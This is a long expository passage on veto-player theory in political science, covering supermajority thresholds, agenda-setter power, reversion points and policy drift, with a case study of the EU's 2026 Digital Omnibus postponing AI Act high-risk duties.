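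The two effects differ because some voting rules make it easier to pass a change without an objector's support. Under simple majority, someone who meets resistance from one member can seek another member's vote instead, and a group with varied views offers more alternatives. Under unanimity, every member is a veto player, so disagreement among members is distance between veto players, which usually makes agreement harder. A qualified majority lies between these cases, and the closer it is to unanimity, the more each disagreement obstructs change.

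The effects also differ in size. The table uses the example of a very large chamber whose members are spread around a centre in a bell curve, equally in every direction, with the status quo one standard deviation from the centre. It shows the size of the winset as a share of its size under simple majority, first with that spread and then with every member half as far from the centre.

| Votes required | Original spread | Half the spread |
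|---|---|---|
| Just over half | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 48% | 71% |
| Two thirds | 24% | 54% |
| Three quarters | 6% | 35% |

Under simple majority, unity makes practically no difference in such a chamber because its yolk is close to a single point. Under a three-quarters rule, halving the spread makes the winset six times as large. Proposition 3 therefore matters most for small or polarised groups, while the reverse effect remains strong however many members vote.

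### How large a majority guarantees a core

Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, found the exact threshold at which a core always exists. With *m* issues, it is necessary and sufficient that the votes required exceed a share

*m*/(*m* + 1)

of all voters. The set of possible policies must be closed, bounded and convex, and voters' preferences must be continuous and convex, which is a much weaker condition than circular indifference curves. The threshold is one half for one issue, two thirds for two issues and 91% for ten.

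These figures are high because they cover the worst case. Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, describe the worst case as *m* + 1 voters, each at one corner of a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions. Whatever the current policy, all but one of them can agree on another policy they prefer. Parties A, B and C are an example, and they have a core only if the rule requires more than two thirds, which here means all three.

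Far smaller majorities can ensure stability when voters are distributed differently. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, gave conditions under which no rival can win 64% of the vote against the average voter's preferred policy, however many issues there are. Crès and Ünver summarise the conditions as requiring that ideal points fill a closed, bounded and convex region and that their density be σ-concave, which in plain terms rules out separate clusters. If voters are spread evenly over a triangle instead of standing at its corners, a straight line separates those who prefer a rival from those who prefer the average position. The rival's side excludes the triangle's centre of gravity, so it can contain at most five ninths of the voters. The largest share a rival can win rises with the number of issues but never exceeds 1 − 1/*e*, about 63.2%.

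A polarised legislature breaks the no-clusters condition, yet it can still have a core at a low threshold. In both of Miller's 435-member chambers, the scattered one and the one with two clusters, a threshold of 230 votes (53%) was enough to produce a core. Crès and Ünver note that constitutions and company charters rarely require more than 70%, although elections often involve dozens of issues. They explain this partly by ideology, which ties positions on many issues to a few underlying dimensions. In studies they cite, two dimensions accounted for 80% to 95% of the variation in votes in nearly every US Congress.

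Miller considers a small core best, ideally one with a single policy, because any outcome can be replaced when the core is empty, and a large core keeps policy from changing when voters change their minds.

### Supermajorities that the written rule does not mention

The US Senate passes bills by simple majority, but a senator can hold up a vote by prolonging debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. Under the rule adopted in 1975 and still in force when Tsebelis wrote in 2000, ending the debate took three fifths of the Senate. With 60 votes necessary, 41 senators could block a bill. (Tsebelis put the number at 40.)

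If 100 senators stand in a line from left to right, the core under this rule runs from the 41st to the 60th. If one party holds 53 seats and the other 47, and their positions do not overlap, the 41st and 60th senators belong to different parties, so the core includes the whole gap between the parties. Under simple majority, the core would lie inside the larger party. Polarisation therefore makes the filibuster more restrictive even when the rule and the seats stay the same.

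Tsebelis used the filibuster to explain a finding that seemed to contradict his theory. David Mayhew had counted important American laws and found about as many under divided government as when one party held the presidency and both chambers. Tsebelis replied that since 1979 the minority party had always held enough Senate seats to filibuster, so important bills needed support from both parties even under unified government. His explanation is consistent with the model, but he offered it after the finding was known. It also covers only years when the minority had enough seats to filibuster and was willing to do so.

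Absences have a similar effect where a rule counts all members and not just those who vote. The European Parliament needs an absolute majority of its members to propose amendments under some procedures. If a share *a* of members is absent or abstains, supporters need more than

(1/2)/(1 − *a*)

of the votes cast. That is two thirds when a quarter of the members are missing and three quarters when a third are missing. As absences approach one half, those present have to be practically unanimous. According to Tsebelis, the Parliament's leaders concentrated votes on Wednesdays for this reason and made attendance a priority.

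The same formula applies when a fixed share of members always votes no. If a quarter of the seats belong to a party that rejects every proposal, a law needs two thirds of the remaining votes to pass. Tsebelis gave the example of six equal parties, one of which opposes everything. A majority requires four parties, and all four must come from the five that are open to persuasion. Governments of the French Fourth Republic sometimes created this problem for themselves by announcing that they would not count Communist votes in their favour.

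Conventions can go further than any of these. The treaties of the European Communities already allowed governments to decide by qualified majority before 1987, but an understanding known as the Luxembourg compromise had made unanimity the norm, so every government held a veto. The Single European Act brought qualified majority voting into use. Tsebelis reported that hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and that member states completed the single market within five years. The change in voting was probably not the only cause, because the governments that accepted it had also just committed themselves to the single market.

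## Who makes the proposal and what applies if nothing is agreed

The winset contains every policy that could replace the status quo, but the veto players can adopt only one of them. If one player drafts a proposal that the others must accept or reject as it stands, that player is the agenda setter and will propose the policy he likes best among those the others would accept. The policies the others would accept depend on what happens if they refuse.

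### Choosing within the winset

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published the standard model of the proposer's power in 1978. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) restates its assumptions. Two players bargain over one issue, and only one of them can make proposals. The proposer knows exactly what the other wants and makes a single offer. If the other refuses, the status quo remains.

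Let *q* be the status quo and *v* the ideal point of the player who can refuse. That player accepts anything between *q* and its mirror image on the other side of *v*, which is

2*v* − *q*

The setter proposes his own ideal point if it lies in this range, and otherwise the acceptable policy nearest to it.

Suppose two veto players have ideal points of 40 and 60, and the status quo is 70. The player at 60 accepts anything from 50 to 70. The player at 40 accepts anything from 10 to 70, so the winset runs from 50 to 70. If the player at 40 makes the proposal, he chooses 50, which leaves the other player no better off than under the status quo. (In practice he might have to offer slightly more than 50 to break the tie.) If the player at 60 makes the proposal, he chooses 60 and gets his ideal point.

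The setter's advantage grows as the default becomes worse for the other player:

| Policy if they don't agree | Both accept | Player at 40 proposes | Player at 60 proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | no change | no change | no change |
| 60 | no change | no change | no change |
| 65 | 55 to 65 | 55 | 60 |
| 70 | 50 to 70 | 50 | 60 |
| 80 | 40 to 80 | 40 | 60 |

As a setter, the player at 40 does better with a default of 80 than with one of 60, although 80 is twice as far from what he wants. The player at 60 will accept 40 to avoid 80. A setter can therefore gain from a default he considers terrible, and may have no interest in improving it. The same is true of a school board that needs voters' approval for its budget. Suppose the board wants to spend 100 and the median voter wants 60. If a rejected budget means spending 50, voters will approve up to 70, but if it means spending 20, they will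 approve the full 100.

The same thing happens with two issues. In the earlier budget example, parties A and B could both gain by moving from 30 billion for each budget to 50 billion for each. If A can make one final offer, it will propose about 42 billion for defence and 58 billion for social security. This is 17 units from A's ideal point but 40 from B's, as far as the status quo was, so A takes the whole gain. Buchanan and Tullock's traders had to haggle over their shares because neither had the sole right to make an offer.

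The right to propose can also matter for a player whom the others absorb. A and B absorb a party that wants 50 and 50, but if that party drafts the proposal, the outcome is 50 and 50. An analyst can therefore leave out absorbed players when working out which proposals could pass, but has to include them when predicting the outcome. Extra veto players who shrink the winset leave the agenda setter fewer options, and if the winset is empty, the right to propose makes no difference.

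When the setter is a committee or a chamber, it may have no single favourite policy because its majorities can cycle. Tsebelis reported, from work he published with Jeannette Money in 1997, that if the members can make enforceable agreements with one another, their proposal will be close to the one a single person at the centre of the group would make.

### Who holds the power to propose

Tsebelis argued that the names "presidential" and "parliamentary" are misleading about legislative power. In most presidential systems the legislature sets the agenda, because it writes the bill and the president can only accept or veto it. In parliamentary systems the government sets the agenda, because it introduces bills and has procedural advantages that keep the final law close to its draft.

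His main example was President Clinton's health care plan. The White House spent two years drafting legislation, but congressional committees then proposed so many contradictory changes that Congress abandoned the project. Tsebelis also noted that American presidents keep asking for an item veto, which they would hardly need if they controlled the content of bills. He was describing the formal right to draft the final text, and he accepted that presidents greatly influence public debate. He also said that who sets the agenda varies by country and sometimes by issue. A president with decree powers, for instance, can set the agenda on the subjects those powers cover.

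The last stage of a procedure can determine who has this power. Under the cooperation procedure, which the European Community adopted in 1987, the European Parliament made the last proposal to the Council, where the national governments vote. Under the first version of the codecision procedure, introduced by the Maastricht Treaty, the Council made a final offer to the Parliament. The Parliament gained a veto but, according to Tsebelis, lost the right to propose. Other scholars disputed this. Where two chambers send their disagreements to a joint committee, the committee becomes the agenda setter, so its membership and voting rule matter. In Germany such a committee decides by simple majority, while in the United States it needs a majority of each chamber's delegation.

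A referendum can bypass the other veto players. If one actor can put a question to the public, and the result overrides ordinary legislation, only that actor's position, the public's position and the status quo affect the outcome. Tsebelis said that such a right "cancels" the existing vetoes. In the budget example, party C's veto kept spending at 30 and 30. Suppose A can call a referendum and the typical voter wants 50 and 50. A's ideal point of 30 and 70 is exactly as far from the voter's as the status quo is. A can therefore win a vote on a proposal very close to its ideal point, and neither B nor C can block it.

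A referendum is expensive, and the actor who calls it may misjudge the public, as Charles de Gaulle did in France in 1969. But the threat of one may make the other veto players give way. Where citizens can place questions on the ballot by collecting signatures, groups compete to be the agenda setter. Tsebelis suspected that the use of paid signature collectors would favour rich groups with extreme aims, so that policy might swing between extremes. He suspected that relying on volunteers would reduce this danger, but he offered no data for this and said he didn't know the rules in different places.

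### Several votes before a deadline

Romer and Rosenthal's setter makes only one offer. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a setter who can make several in a row before a fixed deadline. Each proposal that passes becomes the default for the next vote. The voters look ahead, and the setter cannot promise what she will propose later.

"Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature" proves that an agenda setter with enough rounds of proposals gets her favourite policy from any starting point if and only if, for every other policy, there is some alternative that she and a majority both prefer. The spatial model almost always meets this condition when there are three or more issues.

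In their example there are four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, which the setter ranks in that order. The three voters rank them differently:

- Voter 1: *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*
- Voter 2: *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*
- Voter 3: *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*

The initial default is *z*, and there are three rounds. In the last round, the setter will propose her favourite among the policies that can defeat the default, which moves policy from *x* to *w*, from *y* to *x*, or from *z* to *y*. The voters know this, so if the default is *y* in the second round, they expect approving *x* to lead to *w* and rejecting it to lead to *x*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so they approve. In the first round, the setter proposes *y*. Approving it leads to *w*, while rejecting it leads to *x*, because she can still move policy from *z* to *x* in the two remaining rounds. Voters 1 and 3 therefore approve *y* as well.

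The group ends up with *w*, although all three voters prefer *z*, the policy they started with. McKelvey's theorem allowed similar sequences of changes, but this one does not depend on shortsighted voters. If any one of the three had a veto, that voter could refuse every change and keep *z*. Vetoes can therefore protect people from whoever controls the agenda, as well as preserve old policies.

The setter needs the deadline to succeed. She has much less power in related models where the members can reconsider a policy indefinitely. Ali, Bernheim and their colleagues concluded that a setter without a deadline may benefit from inventing one.

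### What applies when nothing is agreed

So far, "status quo" has meant both the policy in force and the policy that remains if talks fail. These are the same for an ordinary law, which lasts until someone changes it, but they can differ. The reversion point is the policy that legally applies without an agreement, and veto players should judge a proposal against it even when current policy is different.

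If last year's amounts carry over when parliament fails to pass a new budget, they are the reversion point. Tsebelis noted that Kathleen Bawn used this rule to locate the status quo in a study of German budgets. Under this rule, anyone who was happy with last year's amounts can wait. If the authority to spend lapses instead, delay favours whoever minds a shutdown least.

The next table again places the players at 40 and 60 but sets present policy at 50, where neither can persuade the other to move, and varies only the reversion point.

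| What happens without agreement | Both accept | Player at 40 proposes | Player at 60 proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present policy continues at 50 | no change | 50 | 50 |
| The law expires and policy falls to 30 | 30 to 50 | 40 | 50 |
| A stricter duty begins and policy rises to 70 | 50 to 70 | 50 | 60 |

When a law is about to expire, the players who want a weaker law gain the power to delay. Suppose policy is at 50 under the law and would return to 30 if it expired. The player at 40 is equally close to both, so he loses nothing if the law expires, while the player at 60 loses a great deal. Their positions are reversed when a duty is set to begin on a fixed date, because the player at 60 can then wait.

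An expiry date forces a review, and it can therefore also make it possible to change a policy that no coalition could otherwise have changed. The result depends on who makes the proposal and on the reversion point, the policy that applies if nothing is agreed. The date also has to be credible, because if everyone expects a last-minute extension, they will bargain as though the extension, instead of the written default, will follow if they fail to agree.

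### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In 2026 the European Union postponed duties that were about to begin under the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. These duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start of the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to safety law.

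Without the Omnibus, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus took effect. Some official summaries give that date for all high-risk systems. But *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended law, lists a delay of 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for products, so the product duties were originally due in August 2027.

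The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025 because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The Parliament and the Council both had to agree, which made them the two institutional veto players. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission originally wanted the duties to begin once standards and guidance were available, or on the new dates at the latest. The final law fixed the dates.

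The Council and the Parliament both wanted the delay. Conventus Law reported that the Council adopted its position on 13 March and the Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45, and that they already agreed on the postponement and its dates when talks began. In the model's terms, both preferred a delay to the reversion point, so the winset was not empty. Even so, a 12-hour negotiating session on 28 April ended without a deal.

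The dispute was about another part of the package. The Parliament wanted to take AI in products such as medical devices, toys and machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope and leave it to each sector's safety laws, but the Council and the Commission refused. After the talks collapsed, Casovan reminded companies in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that the August date still stood because it was already law.

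Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after another nine hours. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* quotes the Parliament's lead negotiator, Arba Kokalari, as saying that the Parliament had wanted to move 12 laws and the Council had accepted only the one on machinery. The package also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, a measure the Parliament had fought for.

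The outcome fits the model reasonably well. On product safety, the reversion point was close to what the Council wanted, because without a deal all 12 laws would have stayed where they were. The Parliament needed an agreement to change any of them, and it also wanted to avoid the August deadline. It got one change, the machinery exemption, but Germany, a Council member, had also pressed for that, so it may have been an easy concession. Unlike the setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model, neither institution made a single final offer.

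Because the delay was linked to other issues, the Parliament and the Council could each use the deadline to seek concessions on those issues. If they had voted on the delay alone, they could probably have passed it early. *AI Act Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reported in March that groups in the Parliament were considering a two-stage vote to get round their own deadlock over other measures, notably the powers of the EU's AI Office. Adding issues can make agreement easier, but in this case one added issue nearly prevented an agreement that both sides wanted.

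The deadline then sped up the remaining steps. The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. The Council approved it on 29 June. The Union published the regulation on 24 July and brought it into force three days later as a matter of urgency. Unless an EU law specifies another date, it takes effect on the twentieth day after publication, which would have been 13 August, too late to stop the duties from starting.

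A scheduled duty therefore has only limited protection. Its supporters can wait for the date to arrive, but they need at least one veto player to refuse a postponement. In 2026 neither the Parliament nor the Council refused. The same default applies to the new dates, so anyone who wants a further delay will have to persuade both institutions again.

Some effects of the delay may be permanent. Private companies' high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and selling one unit exempts later units of the same type and model. Each extra month before the start date therefore gives companies more time to add exempt systems. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned that some sensitive systems could remain outside the law indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities have a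 separate deadline in August 2030.

The amended Act also has an expiry rule that favours continuity. It gives the Commission power, for five years at a time, to change certain technical parts of the law. That power renews automatically unless either the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. Under an ordinary expiry clause, the power would end if neither institution acted.

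### When the parties lack information

Negotiations never break down in Romer and Rosenthal's model because the setter knows what the other player will accept and proposes that. The failed session in April 2026 shows that real bargaining can break down even when the parties share an important aim. Theorists have recently examined what happens when one party does not know enough about the other or about the proposal itself.

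Ali, Kartik and Kleiner studied a proposer who does not know the other player's ideal point but can keep making offers. Suppose the default is 0, the proposer wants 100, and the other player's ideal point is either 40 or 60. A player at 40 would accept up to 80, and a player at 60 would accept 100. If the proposer starts at 100 and is refused, he will infer that the ideal point is probably 40 and offer 80. A player at 60 prefers 80 to 100, so he also refuses 100 and waits for the lower offer. If the players lose little by waiting, the proposer ends up with 80 whichever player he faces. The economist Ronald Coase described a similar problem for a seller whose customers expect the price to fall.

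The proposer can also use a strategy that Ali and colleagues call leapfrogging, in which he first offers just below 20. A player at 40 accepts, because he expects the next offer to be 100, which he would reject. A player at 60 is equally far from 20 and 100, so he refuses an offer just below 20 and waits for 100. After a refusal, the proposer knows he faces the player at 60 and can credibly insist on 100. In this example, leapfrogging is better for the proposer than a safe offer of 80 if the chance of facing a player at 60 is more than three quarters.

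Several outcomes can be stable in this model. In some, the proposer does as well as if he could commit to a plan in advance, but in others he may do worse than he would if he could make only one offer. Which outcome occurs depends partly on what the players have come to expect of each other.

A veto doesn't prove that the winset is empty. A veto player may prefer the proposal to the status quo but refuse it because he expects a better one. President Obama once vetoed a bill but told Congress he would sign a version that dealt with his concerns.

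Sometimes a veto player is unsure which policy is best for him. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models a proposer who can commission evidence on this. If the player's loss grows with the square of a policy's distance from his ideal point, he accepts an increase of up to twice his expected ideal point, with both measured from the status quo. Suppose his ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere between −100 and 100. He expects it to be 0, so he refuses any increase. A study that reveals only whether it is above 0 has an even chance of raising his expectation to 50, and he will then accept 100. Kim and colleagues found that such persuasion helps the proposer most when the two sides seem likely to disagree.

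A player who cannot judge a proposal may reject one that would benefit him. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga 2026) models a proposer who privately sees a set of possible policies and chooses one. In the main example, a policy is worth *x* to the proposer and 2 − *x* to the responder, while the status quo is worth 0 to both. The value of *x* varies at random and averages 1, so an average policy benefits both sides. But the proposer prefers a high *x*, and the more options he has, the higher the *x* of his favourite tends to be. With three options, the expected *x* of his favourite is about 1.83, which still leaves the responder a small gain on average. With four it is about 2.08, so a responder who can never examine proposals does better to reject them all.

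The result is more surprising when the responder can sometimes evaluate the proposal. Suppose there are eight options and she has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the one proposed. If she always approved proposals she couldn't evaluate, the proposer would offer policies that are bad for her, but if she always refused them, he would have no reason to offer bad policies and she would be wrong to refuse. In equilibrium, she approves only about 17% of the proposals she cannot evaluate. The proposer offers something good for both sides in 84% of cases, but only 34% of all proposals pass.

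The proposer and the veto player would both do better if a lottery, rather than the proposer, chose the policy. His average gain would rise from 0.58 to 0.90, and hers from 0.10 to 1.03. Both can also gain if she is more likely to understand the proposals, mainly because more would then pass. Ali, Mihm and Siga suggest that the US Senate might have been less suspicious of the Treaty of Versailles, which it rejected in 1919, if Woodrow Wilson had involved senators in drafting it.

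## What happens when circumstances change but the rule does not

A law's effects can change even when its wording does not, because prices, technology and family life change around it. The models so far have left this out by treating a rule and its effects as the same thing. Veto players can block an amendment, but they cannot block inflation or the ageing of the population, so their vetoes keep outcomes stable only as long as circumstances stay the same.

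Tsebelis observed that some scholars, mainly political scientists, want governments to be able to adapt to new conditions, while others, mainly economists, want them to be able to promise not to change the rules. Having many vetoes makes a promise not to change the text of a law more credible, but the law's value may still change as circumstances do.

### Drift in the American welfare state

Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, used the word "drift" for changes in a policy's operation or effect that occur without significant changes in its structure. At the time, most scholars thought welfare states had survived the attacks on them since the 1970s. Their leading example was the United States, where conservatives had repeatedly failed to cut popular programmes. The country's many veto players helped to explain this failure. Hacker agreed that most programmes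 had survived, but argued that they covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced.

The federal minimum wage is the simplest case. Congress sets it in dollars, with no automatic adjustment for inflation. The minimum stayed at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 while consumer prices rose by almost half, so it lost about a third of its buying power although nobody had voted to cut it. People who wanted a lower minimum only had to block an increase, which is much easier than passing a law in a system with many vetoes. Hacker and Pierson used the same example in *Stalemate State* to argue that gridlock is not neutral.

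Health insurance is a more complicated case. In 1974 Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, mainly to regulate pensions. A clause that hardly anyone noticed at the time exempted health plans from state regulation if employers paid the medical bills directly instead of buying insurance. Large employers rushed to set up such plans, which also let them stop sharing costs with other firms. After that they only had to keep Congress from revising the clause, which according to Hacker they did fairly easily. The share of workers with health insurance from their own employer fell from 66% in 1979 to 54% in 1998. Hacker attributed the decline mainly to medical costs rising much faster than wages, but the exemption obstructed states that tried to extend coverage.

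Hacker accepted that drift can be accidental. He called it political when people could see the gap between a policy's aims and its effects, and opponents deliberately blocked attempts to close it. The Family and Medical Leave Act, for instance, passed in 1993 only after more than a decade of dilution and two presidential vetoes. Hacker also compared the United States with 12 other countries, where taxes and benefits came to reduce inequality by about 10% more than before, on average. In the United States, they reduced it slightly less in 1997 than in 1986. The comparison suggests that governments could adapt, but it does not prove that vetoes stopped the American government from doing so, because the countries differed in many other ways, including what their voters wanted.

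Laws can drift for reasons other than inflation. In *Litigating Policy Drift*, Hackett distinguished frozen thresholds from frozen categories. The minimum wage is a frozen threshold. In *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, Callander and Krehbiel (2012) gave an American tax rule on "carried interest" as an example of drift, and this looks more like a frozen category. The rule was meant to encourage investment in real estate, but it came to let managers of private equity and venture capital funds pay a lower rate of tax on their fees. Hackett found that people have trouble challenging drift in court, partly because the injury is hard to identify.

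### A rule plus a shock

Callander and Krehbiel modelled drift by separating the rule from its outcome:

*x* = *r* + *s*

Here *r* is the rule, *s* is a shock from outside politics, and *x* is the outcome. The players care about the outcome but can vote only on the rule.

Suppose a rule of 50 initially produces an outcome of 50, and two veto players want outcomes of 40 and 60. A shock of 5 then moves the outcome to 55. The player at 40 would like to lower the rule, but the player at 60 has gained from the shock and refuses. The outcome still lies between their ideal points, so the rule stays at 50.

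A shock of 25 moves the outcome to 75, which is too high for both players. The player at 60 now accepts any outcome from 45 to 75. The player at 40 accepts all of those and some lower ones, so the two can agree on anything in that range. If the player at 40 proposes, he will choose 45 and cut the rule from 50 to 20. If the player at 60 proposes, he will choose 60 and cut the rule to 35. Both outcomes are in the core, so whichever the players adopt will stay in place until another shock.

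A large shock therefore opens policy to change for a short time, and the vetoes then protect the first agreement the players reach, which need not resemble the old arrangement. A worse default gives the agenda setter more power, so the right to propose matters most after a large shock. After a shock of 12, the player at 40 would propose 58 and the player at 60 would propose 60, so it hardly matters who proposes. After a shock of 30 or more, which transformative AI might well be, the proposer can get his own ideal point.

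The speed of the change also matters, because slow drift favours the veto player it moves towards. Suppose that the outcome rises by 1 every year instead of jumping by 25. For ten years the player at 60 refuses every correction, because each rise brings the outcome closer to what he wants. In the eleventh year it reaches 61, and he agrees to bring it back to somewhere between 59 and 61. From then on the two players offset each further rise, and the outcome stays near 60. The player at 40 never gets an outcome near 45, which he could have won after a sudden jump. Slow drift favoured employers who wanted a lower minimum wage in the same way.

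This assumes that the players can amend the rule every year without difficulty. If amendments are difficult, they may wait until the outcome reaches, say, 65, and the range of possible agreements will then be wider, from 55 to 65.

### Shocks that divide the players

A shock of 25 makes an agreement possible because it affects both players the same way. Many shocks affect players differently. For example, higher energy prices hurt a region that imports fuel and help one that exports it.

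The model can allow for this by giving each player his own shock. A player who wants an outcome of 40 and faces a shock of 25 wants a rule of 15, since 15 + 25 = 40. The players can change the rule only if both want to move it in the same direction. In the table, the rule starts at 50.

| Shock to player at 40 | Shock to player at 60 | Rules they now want | Can the rule change? |
|---|---|---|---|
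| +25 | +25 | 15 and 35 | Yes, downwards |
| +25 | +5 | 15 and 55 | No |
| +25 | −25 | 15 and 85 | No |
| −15 | none | 55 and 60 | Yes, upwards |

In the third row, the most discouraging case, both players started 10 units from the rule they wanted and are now 35 units away, but one needs a lower rule and the other a higher one. The rules they want were 20 units apart before the shock and are now 70 apart. A crisis can therefore leave both players worse off and still make the rule harder to replace. With a single rule for everyone, no change can help them both. Both could gain if the law could set a separate rule for each player's region or industry and neither player cared about the other's rule.

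In the second row, the player at 40 suffers badly, but the player at 60 has gained a little and has no reason to support a change. The rule will not come down until the shock to the player at 60 exceeds 10, however large the shock to the player at 40. Something similar happened in American health insurance. The decline of shared insurance hurt small firms and people with expensive illnesses, while the large employers who might have supported a new law had found a way to protect themselves.

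In the last row, the shock affects only the player at 40, but it lowers his outcome so much that he now wants a higher rule, as the player at 60 already did. To predict whether a shock will make policy change possible, an analyst has to know how it changes the rule each veto player wants, and the total damage is a poor guide to that.

### Why players may refuse a change they want now

The players in these examples judge each proposal by its immediate result. In reality they may also worry about what comes next, because a law they pass today will be the default in later negotiations. Dziuda and Loeper (2011) studied this effect in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, giving the example of public spending in a recession. Everyone may want to spend more temporarily, but fiscal conservatives may vote against an increase because they expect their opponents to veto cuts once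 the economy recovers. In a boom, the other side may refuse cuts for the same reason.

The rule-plus-shock model can show how strong this motive is. Suppose a recession lowers the outcome from 50 to 20 for one year. Raising the rule from 50 to 70 would bring the outcome up to 40, which is what the player at 40 wants. But when the recession ends, a rule of 70 will produce an outcome of 70. If the player at 60 then makes the proposal, he will offer to lower it only to 60. The player at 40 would be 20 units better off for one year and 10 units worse off in every later year. If he expects at least three ordinary years to follow and cares about each year equally, he does best to refuse any increase, even though both players would like one now.

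In Dziuda and Loeper's model, two players choose between a left-wing and a right-wing policy in every period, and the current policy stays unless both agree to replace it. Their preferences change with circumstances, but one player is always further to the right than the other. Each player votes for the policy he would want as the default in a future dispute, unless the other policy is much better for him at the moment. In one example, both players prefer the right-wing policy on average, though one of them only barely. They want different policies 34% of the time but vote for different policies 77% of the time.

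This behaviour reinforces itself. If a player expects more disagreement, he expects today's policy to last longer, so he has more reason to insist on the policy he prefers as a default. His opponent reasons the same way, and the disagreement they both expected occurs. When players are patient and their preferences are far enough apart, they may stop responding to circumstances altogether. In the version published in 2016, Dziuda and Loeper reported that under certain conditions this can happen even to players whose preferences are almost identical.

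That result qualifies Tsebelis's claim about distance. In his model, two veto players who want nearly the same thing can block very little, because their core is tiny. But they can block much more if they think ahead and expect to disagree occasionally. Dziuda and Loeper also found that requiring more players to agree makes agreement harder to reach and makes each player defend his preferred default more stubbornly. The problem disappears under simple majority rule with players ranked from left to right, because the same pivotal player can change the policy again whenever he likes.

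*Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2018) extended this analysis to a more general model of lawmaking. Players vote in a more polarised way when the rules require broader consensus, when circumstances are more volatile, and when they expect future policymakers to be further apart. Dziuda and Loeper concluded that earlier research had underestimated how much checks and balances slow change. An earlier draft, *Voting Rules in a Changing Environment* (Loeper and Dziuda, 2014), explained this partly by players' preference for policies that will make their own consent necessary in later votes.

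The first agreement after a shock may therefore be harder to reach than one would expect from the winset. If the players know that vetoes will protect the agreement, they have more reason to fight over its terms. The problem is worst when the shock is temporary or likely to recur. After a permanent shock of 25, with no further shocks expected, the player at 40 doesn't have to fear a return to normal, and refusing a deal would leave both players with an outcome of 75.

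Older explanations of delay rely on uncertainty. Dziuda and Loeper cite 1991 work by Fernandez and Rodrik, and by Alesina and Drazen, in which reforms stall because people do not know who will gain and who will lose. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, players can fail to act even when they know each other's preferences perfectly.

### Changing the default

Since the trouble comes from today's policy becoming tomorrow's default, one remedy is to set the default differently. If the spending increase expires with the recession, the rule goes back to 50, so the player at 40 can safely accept the increase. The British income tax works this way, because Parliament has to renew it every year. Another option is to tie the default to circumstances, as many countries do when they link benefits to inflation. This also prevents drift, because the benefit keeps its buying power without a new vote.

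Dziuda and Loeper proved that if someone can choose the best default in advance for each state of the economy, the players together do at least as well as they would under the usual arrangement, in which each agreement carries over as the next default. The result is limited because the players would first have to agree on those defaults. A single fixed default for all states of the economy can do worse than the usual arrangement, especially when good and bad times each last for years.

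Voting rules that make it easier to move policy in one direction may have the opposite of their intended effect. Under the US Senate's budget rules, a measure that increases the deficit can need 60 votes, while one that reduces it needs only a simple majority. Dziuda and Loeper suggested that this asymmetry may hinder deficit reduction. A senator who would accept a temporary cut knows that restoring the money later will take 60 votes, so he may oppose the cut.

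Veto players may even choose an inefficient policy because it will be easier to remove. *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* (2018) models several veto players who must respond to a shock and know that their response will become the next default. Players who would defend an efficient programme after the emergency will be more willing to give up an inefficient one, so its opponents risk less by accepting it. In some cases, having the inefficient option makes all the players better off, because without it they would have done nothing.

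### Letting an agency adjust the rule

Callander and Krehbiel found another remedy, which works if the players act before they know which way a shock will go. Suppose the rule is 50, and next year a shock is equally likely to raise or lower the outcome by 10. Either way, one of the two players will get exactly what he wants and refuse to adjust the rule. They could promise now to offset the shock, but the player who gained from it would have no reason to keep the promise.

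The two veto players can instead give an agency the power to change the rule as needed. Callander and Krehbiel assumed that a player's loss is the square of his distance from the outcome. Without the agency, the player at 40 loses 100 this year and either 0 or 400 next year, for an expected total of 300. If the agency keeps the outcome at 50, he loses 100 each year, for a total of 200. The player at 60 gains as much. Both would accept any agency that aimed at an outcome between about 47.8 and 52.2.

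When the agency adjusts the rule after a later shock, one of the players will wish it had not. He cannot take away the agency's powers, because the other player will veto that. The vetoes that stop the players from adjusting the rule themselves also stop them from reversing their decision to delegate. In Callander and Krehbiel's model, the agency has no special expertise, and its only advantage is that it can act when the legislature is deadlocked.

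The benefit depends on how much the players dislike risk. If a player's loss were equal to his distance from the outcome, the agency would make no difference in this example, because an even chance of being 0 or 20 units away would be as good as being 10 units away for certain. Callander and Krehbiel also showed that whoever drafts the law will usually restrict the agency to pull the average outcome towards his own ideal point. The outcome then fluctuates again, and every player loses something from the fluctuation. The offer also has to come before the shock, because once everyone can see who gained, the winner will no longer agree to an agency that would take his gain away.

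### Policies that wear out

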